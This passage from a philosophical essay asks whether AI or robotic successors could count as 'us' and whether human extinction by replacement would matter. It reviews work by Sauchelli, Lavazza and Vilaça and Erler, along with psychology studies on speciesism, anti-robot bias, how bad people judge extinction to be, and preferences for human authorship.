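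The llamas' takeover does seem worse, but partly because they sterilized the chimps, which would be wrong whoever did it. Even if the chimps had freely stopped having young, the llamas wouldn't be their descendants. They wouldn't be their pupils either, since the chimps only wanted to eat them. If the chimps had instead raised the llamas in their families and taught them everything they knew, the llamas would seem much more like adopted children. An AI trained on human writing resembles llamas raised this way at least as much as it resembles the llamas in the essay. So the essay shows that coming after someone doesn't make you their heir, but it doesn't refute Moravec's view that teaching is a kind of descent.

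Evolution was also less orderly than the gradual path the essay accepts. Our ape ancestors did not endorse the genetic changes in their descendants, and Neanderthals disappeared after our ancestors spread into their lands, although many living people carry a little of their DNA.

Endorsement has its own weakness, because people can approve of each small change without approving of the overall result. Parents might not mind that their children care slightly less about music than they do. If that happened in each of a hundred generations, nobody would sing, and the first parents might be appalled.

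According to the essay, it might even be fine for a family to upload themselves and evolve at enormous speed inside a computer, so long as the simulation was accurate and every generation in it really lived. The boundary therefore depends on an unbroken line of generations, each valuable for its own sake, rather than on biology. It could include the copied mind and the humans who, as Yudkowsky hopes, grow into Minds themselves.

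### Could some AIs be some of us?

People who warn that AI could wipe us out seldom explain who "we" are. Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, points out that some of them define the group very broadly. Nick Bostrom writes about the extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life", and Toby Ord wants "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to. A machine that replaced us might fit either description.

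Sauchelli thinks these writers need a definition that includes some of our descendants but leaves out dangerous AIs. He suggests a property he calls *H*. A being has H if it is a *Homo sapiens* or another biological organism with the right relation to *Homo sapiens*. That relation can include having human ancestors and being able to appreciate and develop human culture. An AI would not have H, but our descendants would if, for example, environmental damage turned them into a new species that still spoke some of our languages and improved on our technology.

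Whether H is a good definition depends on what sort of thing we are. According to *animalism*, each of us is a living organism. Sauchelli imagines an environment so degraded that people can keep their brains working only by gradually replacing the rest of their bodies with non-biological parts. An animalist who relied on H would have to call this extinction, even if the procedure worked and the people later decided to return to biological bodies. Sauchelli suspects that many who worry about extinction would disagree.

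On the rival *psychological approach*, we are minds. People who think they could survive as uploads must reject H as a definition of "us", because they expect to go on existing without meeting it. Whether an AI could be one of us depends on what minds require. If the relevant kind of consciousness needs living tissue, an ordinary AI can't be one of us. Sauchelli thinks that if it needs only the right functional organisation, some AIs might count, perhaps as "our exceptionally gifted brethren".

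This would change what counts as extinction. If a pandemic killed every biological human and such AIs had tried but failed to save them, that would be a catastrophe, but some of us would still exist. The psychological approach also adds new ways to go extinct. If we can't survive without continuous memories, an event that erased everyone's memories might end humanity even if every human body stayed alive.

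Sauchelli doesn't argue for either theory. He doubts that an AI, at least of the current kind, can be one of us, because he isn't convinced that digital systems can have our kind of consciousness. He adds that AIs might deserve as much moral recognition as we do even if they don't belong to humanity.

But the psychological approach doesn't give Ben the boundary he needs. If being the right sort of mind were enough to be one of us, conscious aliens with memories and plans would qualify, and "us" would mean little more than "persons". H might suit Ben better, even if he could survive without it. A Basque patriot can be loyal to other Basques without thinking that any of them would cease to exist if they stopped being Basque.

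But Ben would have to explain why biology matters. Finneron-Burns defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, partly because it may matter to us that human bodies are the ones achieving things. Sauchelli replies that we need a strong enough reason for this kinship to matter. It is fair to ask this of anyone who wants human authorship, since two researchers could have the same thoughts and make the same effort in very different bodies.

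### Heirs made in our likeness

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, suggest building successors that resemble us as closely as possible, as a last resort if something such as a changing climate or an incurable virus were about to kill everyone. Humanoid robots would observe particular people and learn to reproduce their posture, knowledge, affections and tastes. Building billions of these robots would probably be impossible, so someone would have to decide whom to copy and which traits to leave out. Lavazza and Vilaça would leave much of this to an algorithm, because people would disagree too much.

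They take the idea from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother plans for a robot called Klara to replace her seriously ill daughter, Josie, if Josie dies. Near the end of the book, Klara decides that what made Josie special was inside the people who loved her, not inside Josie herself. If so, a robot that outlived everyone who loved Josie could copy her perfectly and still lack what made her special.

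Lavazza and Vilaça accept that their robots would probably not be conscious in the way we are. They think the robots could still preserve part of humanity's value by behaving well, and might later recover the rest by restarting life from chemicals or developing conscious machines.

Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, worries that this plan would divert effort from preventing extinction. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors*, reply that people can do both, just as they can insure against a loss and still try to prevent it.

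Erler's other, more serious objection is that if we are our memories, beliefs and desires, and these can exist without consciousness, we might survive our own extinction as unconscious machines. He doubts this would be worth much. Few people would want extra years as a sleepwalker, even if they became brilliant at chess or finished a novel that nobody would consciously read. So on some theories a being could be one of us and still give Ben little reason to care how things went for it. If the successors were conscious and we survived as them, Erler would call our extinction "benign", because the members of our species would outlive it.

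In their reply to Erler, Lavazza and Vilaça also consider hybrid successors, which would connect digital devices to brain organoids (small, lab-grown models of the human brain). These hybrids might be more likely to be conscious. They would also make the biological tests harder to apply, because each would be partly human tissue.

The philosopher Walter Glannon asked whether successors with silicon brains would be categorically different from us. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction*, think this is uncertain. They cite a study in which GPT-4 closely resembled randomly chosen people on a personality questionnaire and in tests of traits such as trust and fairness. This is weak evidence of kinship, because a good actor can answer a questionnaire as someone else would, and aliens who share our values might give the same answers as we do.

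Glannon also wondered whether successors that always chose rightly would lack our "freedom to fall". Lavazza and Vilaça answer that the robots wouldn't be infallible, because they would need some freedom to cope with an unpredictable world. They do expect the robots to start without some of our selfish and aggressive tendencies, which would make them more like the humans we would like to be than the humans we are. G. A. Cohen hesitated to eliminate even envy, so he might not have recognised them as his own.

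### Too narrow or too wide

Ben wants a boundary that includes his changed descendants but excludes the machines that might replace them. A narrow boundary, such as species, excludes the machines but eventually excludes the descendants too, so he would have no more loyalty to the people of the third future than to the minds of the fourth. A wide boundary, such as culture, includes the descendants but also any machine that carries on what we taught it, so his loyalty would give him no reason to prefer a human future to that machine's.

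Ben needs a better reason to adopt Sauchelli's H than that it gives him the answers he wants. The most promising reason for loyalty to humans was their shared history, but that picks out a different group. A robot that had worked beside human nurses for forty years would share a history with them, whereas human descendants who had lost touch with Earth ten thousand years ago would share much less with the humans who stayed. Someone who bases partiality on shared history has no obvious reason to require ancestry as well.

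Lavazza and Vilaça give an example of a very wide boundary. They suggest that even a superintelligence that replaced all humans might be our "super-successor", because humans created and educated it. They compare it to Cain, who killed his brother Abel and then had descendants of his own. Erler thinks such a machine would more likely be an unconscious tool pursuing some goal in a perverse way, such as giving everyone cancer to find a cure faster.

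The comparison with Cain also suggests that a wide boundary is less dangerous than it looks. Cain belonged to the family, but that didn't give him the right to kill his brother. Ben could likewise accept the machines as his people and still object if they pushed the rest of his people aside. He would lose his reason to prefer humans only when nobody was pushing them aside.

### Membership by degrees

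Perhaps we don't need a line between beings who count as one of us and beings who don't. Ben feels closer to his sister than to his second cousin, and he doesn't have to decide exactly where his family ends. He could treat membership in humanity the same way.

Suppose he gives the well-being of full members three times the weight of a complete stranger's. If *d* is a being's degree of membership, from 0 to 1, its weight is 1 + 2*d*. A human future with 100 units of well-being is then worth 300 to him, and a successor future has to contain 300 ÷ (1 + 2*d*) units to match it. With some invented degrees of membership, the results are:

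| Successors | Membership | Weight | Units needed to match the human future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aliens with no connection to us | 0 | 1 | 300 |
| AIs trained on human writing | 0.2 | 1.4 | About 214 |
| Robots raised in human families | 0.6 | 2.2 | About 136 |
| Slightly changed descendants | 0.9 | 2.8 | About 107 |

On this approach, membership can fade over the generations, but no generation of descendants suddenly becomes strangers. If each generation had 99 per cent of the membership of the one before, people a hundred generations from now would have about 37 per cent, and those five hundred generations from now less than 1 per cent. Ben's loyalty could then favour his descendants over aliens for a few thousand years, but hardly for a million. That may be reasonable, since few people care much about their own family line that far ahead.

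But even if being one of us is a matter of degree, Ben still needs to know what to measure. Suppose one successor has human ancestors but no interest in anything humans did, while another is a robot that grew up on our songs and sings them to its own children. To judge which is closer to us, he has to decide how much ancestry and culture matter, and the five tests differ on that.

Degrees of membership are also dangerous when people apply them to one another. If culture or values determine how much someone belongs, some living humans will belong less than others, as racists have always claimed. Ben could avoid this by counting every *Homo sapiens* as a full member and letting only other beings belong by degrees. But then a robot who had been his neighbour for fifty years could never count for quite as much as a human he had never met, which Ben might find hard to justify.

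If Ben accepts that consequence, he can rank the third future below the first and above the fourth, and closer to the first the less his descendants have changed. AIs trained on human writing don't really belong in the fourth future, because its minds have no connection to us. Ben would probably place a future run by these AIs somewhere between the third and the fourth, and he might move it higher if they had first spent a few centuries living and working with humans.

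## What people judge about authorship and species

Ana and Ben are invented, and the reactions to cases so far have come mostly from philosophers. Psychologists have asked thousands of other people how much species matters to them and how bad human extinction would be, but have rarely asked them to compare humans with beings who could replace us.

### Humans, dogs and pigs

In *The moral standing of animals*, Caviola, Everett and Faber (2019) developed a questionnaire to measure speciesism. People rate on a seven-point scale how far they agree with statements such as "Morally, animals always count for less than humans". Across five studies, answers varied a good deal between people but were stable over four weeks. High scorers were less inclined to give money or time to help animals. They also tended to score higher on measures of racism, sexism and homophobia.

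Experiments that force a choice give similar results. *Speciesism in everyday language* reviews evidence that people give more to causes that help humans, and that they prefer a self-driving car to save a human and kill a dog rather than the reverse. People are also more reluctant to sacrifice one human to save several humans than to sacrifice one pig to save several pigs.

*Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* reports that people give humans more protection than animals even when the animals have higher cognitive abilities, and even when the humans can't suffer and arguably have no interests at all. So people don't seem to favour humans only because they think humans have richer minds. This supports what Williams said about the burning building, as a description of how people think, and counts against Savulescu's claim that people really value the characteristics that make someone a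 person. Kagan's view could still explain some of the finding, since a human with severe brain damage could have been a person. To test his claim about Superman, researchers would have to ask people to choose between a human person and a person of another species.

Young children seem to favour humans much less than adults do. Wilks and colleagues (2021) asked 5- to 9-year-olds and adults whom to save when different numbers of humans and animals were in danger. Almost all the adults would save one human rather than a hundred dogs or pigs. Many of the children valued a dog's life as much as a human's. The children cared less about pigs, but most would still save ten pigs rather than one human. *Reasoning to Justify Eating Animals Varies With Age* mentions a recent replication in Poland and a British study in which 9- to 11-year-olds scored lower than adults on a standard measure of speciesism.

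People may favor dogs over pigs because they share their lives with dogs and mostly don't with pigs. Loyalty to one's own species doesn't easily explain the preference, since neither animal is human. Intelligence doesn't explain it either, because pigs are probably at least as clever as dogs. If partiality does come from a shared life, people might become more loyal to robots they had lived with for years than to robots they had only read about.

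### One face, two labels

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, studied beings more like possible successors. In the first of their six experiments, they showed 204 people a picture of either a human or one of today's slightly eerie humanoid robots. They told some of those who saw a human that the picture showed a human, and told others that it showed an advanced robot. People expected to feel less comfortable with the supposed robot than with the human, but more comfortable than with the real robots.

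The pictures of the "robot" and the human were the same, so the label must have caused the difference, though it could have done so by changing what people believed. In later experiments, De Freitas and colleagues found that because the robots had no biological origin, people denied that they had qualities that are hard to observe, such as consciousness and the ability to experience meaning. When the researchers described the robots as capable of consciousness, people became more comfortable, but they still worried about human distinctiveness.

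De Freitas and colleagues conclude that people deny robots human qualities when it suits them, and not on rational grounds. That seems too harsh as an account of all six experiments. Nobody knows whether a machine that behaves exactly like a human would be conscious, so a careful person could doubt it without prejudice. The last experiment is better evidence of self-interest. Working in hazardous places is no evidence that robots can't understand being harmed, but people who read that the robots did such work were more likely to deny that they could, and showed less moral concern for them.

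But most of these experiments presented robots as employees, such as service staff, and asked people about things like how comfortable they felt. Someone might feel uneasy with a robot receptionist and still think its life mattered as much as anyone's.

### How bad would extinction be?

Parfit expected most people to disagree with him about how much worse extinction is than a disaster that a few people survive. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this with three outcomes:

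- (A) There is no catastrophe.
- (B) A catastrophe immediately kills 80 per cent of the world's population.
- (C) A catastrophe immediately kills everyone.

They used 80 per cent instead of Parfit's 99 to make it more plausible that humanity could recover. Participants ranked the outcomes, and those who put A first and C last then said whether the difference between A and B or between B and C was greater. Someone who chooses the second difference thinks extinction is *uniquely* bad, meaning much worse than a disaster from which people could recover.

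The researchers also tried four variations. One replaced people with zebras, and another made people sterile instead of killing them. A third reminded participants that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived. In the fourth, survival led to a very long future, "better than today in every conceivable way", without war, crime or sadness. This table gives the percentage in each group who found extinction uniquely bad:

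| Version | British sample (1,251 people) | US sample (855) | Oxford students (196) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23 | 19 | 37 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | not tested |
| Sterility | 47 | 29 | not tested |
| Reminder about the long term | 50 | 39 | not tested |
| Very good future | 77 | 67 | 77 |

So Parfit was right about most people, at least until they heard how good the future would be. The sterility version made a clear difference in Britain and a smaller one in the United States that fell just short of statistical significance. Schubert and colleagues also gave the basic version to people whose main cause was preventing such catastrophes. Of the 28 who gave the expected ranking, 24 found extinction uniquely bad without prompting.

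The table doesn't measure how bad people think extinction is. More people found extinction uniquely bad for zebras than for humans, but presumably few of them thought losing all the zebras would be worse than losing all the humans. They may have cared less about the 80 per cent of zebras that died in the smaller disaster, so the loss of the species was the main thing left to consider.

The version with the very good future also differs from the basic version in more than one way. Participants who read it learned that if everyone died, "all of human knowledge and culture will be lost forever", so some may have minded losing the culture more than losing the happiness. In every version, when humans die out, nobody replaces them. The results therefore show that people care about having a good future rather than none, which Ana, Ben and Shiller could all accept.

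The experiment would be much more useful here with an extra outcome in which everyone becomes sterile and humans die out peacefully, but other conscious minds inherit human knowledge and have the same wonderful future. People who thought this almost as good as human survival would mostly be valuing what the future contained, while people who thought it almost as bad as an empty planet would be valuing humans.

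Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked people whether it would be bad if humans went extinct within a hundred years. In samples of 185 and 251 Americans and 143 Chinese participants, between 66 and 70 per cent said it would be bad, and between 21 and 27 per cent said it would be neither good nor bad. Fewer than one in ten said it would be good. Most participants imagined a catastrophe with great suffering, but on average they thought extinction would be bad even without the suffering.

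One of the reasons they endorsed most strongly was that extinction would mean the loss of all human progress. This sounds like Knutzen's concern for unfinished projects. But "human progress" could mean progress that humans make or the progress made so far, and successors could preserve only the second.

Shiller's argument depends on the premise that we have reason to create good lives, which the public doesn't clearly accept. When Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint of 4. People who thought so were slightly more likely to think extinction is bad.

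### Would people accept being replaced?

There doesn't seem to be a sound survey that directly measures whether people think it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity. The closest wording comes from a campaign group, the Future of Life Institute. In its *New Poll* (2026), 80 per cent of 1,004 likely US voters preferred an approach in which "AI serves people, and does not replace them", and 10 per cent preferred the alternative.

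But the first approach also kept humans in charge, protected children and privacy, prevented concentrations of power and held companies responsible for harm. The alternative was fast progress without heavy rules, with markets deciding what works, and it didn't mention replacing anyone. A voter who would accept robots replacing humanity might still have chosen the first approach because she was worried about her children. Many voters probably also thought "replace" referred to jobs.

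Other pollsters have asked about control or danger. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that eight in ten Americans want AI kept under human control. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. Someone can, like Ben, want both control and safety without caring who makes the discoveries. Almost anyone would worry about dying, whatever they thought of the machines that came afterwards.

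A poll by Blue Rose Research comes closer to asking about the second future, in which humans live well while machines do the important work. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that the firm asked slightly more than 2,000 Americans about Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia, and that respondents didn't find these visions attractive. They may have disliked having nothing important to do, but they may also have doubted that a company's utopia would turn out as its founders promise, or disliked depending on the government for an income. A good survey would have to tell people to assume that everyone is safe and comfortable, and then check that they did.

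### The same picture by a human or a machine

Researchers have tested authorship more directly with art. Bellaiche and colleagues (2023), in *Humans versus AI*, showed people AI-generated pictures randomly labeled as made by a human or by an AI. People liked the pictures labeled as human-made more and rated them more beautiful, more profound and worth more. In a second study, the label's effect on ratings of liking and beauty depended partly on how much effort people thought had gone into a picture and on whether they thought it told a story.

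People may rate a picture lower when it is labelled as AI-made because they assume that it took a few seconds and no skill, and that nobody felt anything while making it. Some may suspect fraud, or resent a company that trained its system on artists' work without paying them. Any of these reactions could lower ratings even if people don't value human authorship for its own sake. Beliefs about effort can change ratings even when every author is human. In experiments by Kruger and colleagues (2004), people rated a poem higher when they believed the poet had spent longer on it.

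To separate these explanations, researchers could give everyone the same short novel and vary one fact about its author at a time:

- *Effort.* A human wrote it over six years, or in a weekend.
- *Consciousness.* The machine that wrote it has experiences, or has none.
- *Honesty.* The cover names the machine, or a human passes the novel off as her own.
- *Species.* A human wrote it over six years, or a conscious alien did.

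Only the last comparison tests for a preference for human authors. Suppose readers give the novel 8 out of 10 if a human spent six years on it, 5 if an unconscious machine produced it in an hour, 6 if a human wrote it in a weekend, and 7.5 if an alien spent six years on it. Effort then seems to account for two of the three points between the first two scores, species for only half a point, and consciousness perhaps for the other half. Comparing only the first two scores would make the preference for humans look larger.

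Each reader should see only one version, because people who saw both could guess what the experiment was about. The researchers would also have to check what readers believed, because the experiments with robots show that people don't automatically accept that a machine is conscious when a researcher tells them so.

The results would also depend on what readers were asked to rate. A beautiful novel can be a minor achievement. Ana could think the alien's novel as good as the human's, while Ben, like the father at the sports day, hoped his own side would win the prize. Researchers should ask readers separately how good the novel is, how great an achievement it was, whether the world is better if a human wrote it, and who they hope wrote it. Most existing ratings of art measure only the first, but the last two matter most for the future.

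### Evidence of what matters, or a bias?

Even if researchers did all this and found that most people want humans to write the novels and make the discoveries, philosophers would still disagree about what to do with the result.

The result would be about as direct as evidence can be for people who think, like Yudkowsky, that the future has to be built out of our preferences. People who think some futures are better whatever anyone prefers could also use it, because moral theories have to be tested against judgments about cases, and a judgment that most people share in both China and America at least deserves an explanation.

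People's answers depend on the question. In one of Coleman and colleagues' samples, 63 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be "the very highest priority" of governments and society. In another, people who ranked eight issues put it below health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. A short reminder about the long term doubled the proportion of British participants who found extinction uniquely bad. So anyone who treats surveys as evidence of what people value has to decide which answers to count.

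The natural choice is to rely on the answers people give when they know the relevant facts and have thought about them. Schubert and colleagues found that participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. This is some evidence that reflection favors that view, but the test measures whether people resist a tempting wrong answer to a puzzle, which may have little to do with judging possible futures well.

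Other philosophers would treat a preference for humans as a bias to correct, and some psychological research supports them. People who score high on speciesism tend to score high on racism and sexism, which suggests that the same habits of mind may contribute to all three. But the speciesism scale mostly measures whether people think humans may do as they like with animals. One of Williams's resisters could be a vegetarian who scores very low on it and still not want aliens to run human affairs.

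The research on children seems to show that adults learned to put humans first, perhaps from people who wanted to keep eating pigs. That wouldn't make the belief wrong, since people also have to learn that slavery is wrong. And if five-year-olds had favoured humans as strongly as adults do, critics could have called that a prejudice produced by evolution. A belief's origin can't count against it if any other origin would have counted against it equally.

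The critics' best evidence is that people think less of a mind when they have a use for it. De Freitas and colleagues mention a study in which people judged kangaroos less capable of suffering after reading that they were food animals. If people do this to kangaroos and robots, they will probably do it to successors whose labour they want, so their preference for humans will rest partly on a mistake that suits them. This is a strong reason to distrust what people say about whether machines are conscious, but it doesn't show what they would want if they got the facts right. Someone may accept that the machines are conscious, happy and brilliant, and still hope that humans finish physics.

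Whether that hope is a bias depends on what the person thinks it shows. If she thinks a human discovery is worth more from anyone's point of view, it should worry her that humans would probably think so even if it were false. Aliens would probably think the same of their own discoveries, and humans and aliens can't both be right. Bostrom and Ord's reversal test raises a similar suspicion.

Ben cares about his people, and he isn't making a claim that an alien would have to accept. A psychologist who explains why he cares hasn't shown that he is wrong about anything. A mother who learns that hormones account for much of her love has no reason to love her daughter less. But a racist could say the same about his own loyalty, so Ben still has to justify his, and he can't do that with a survey.
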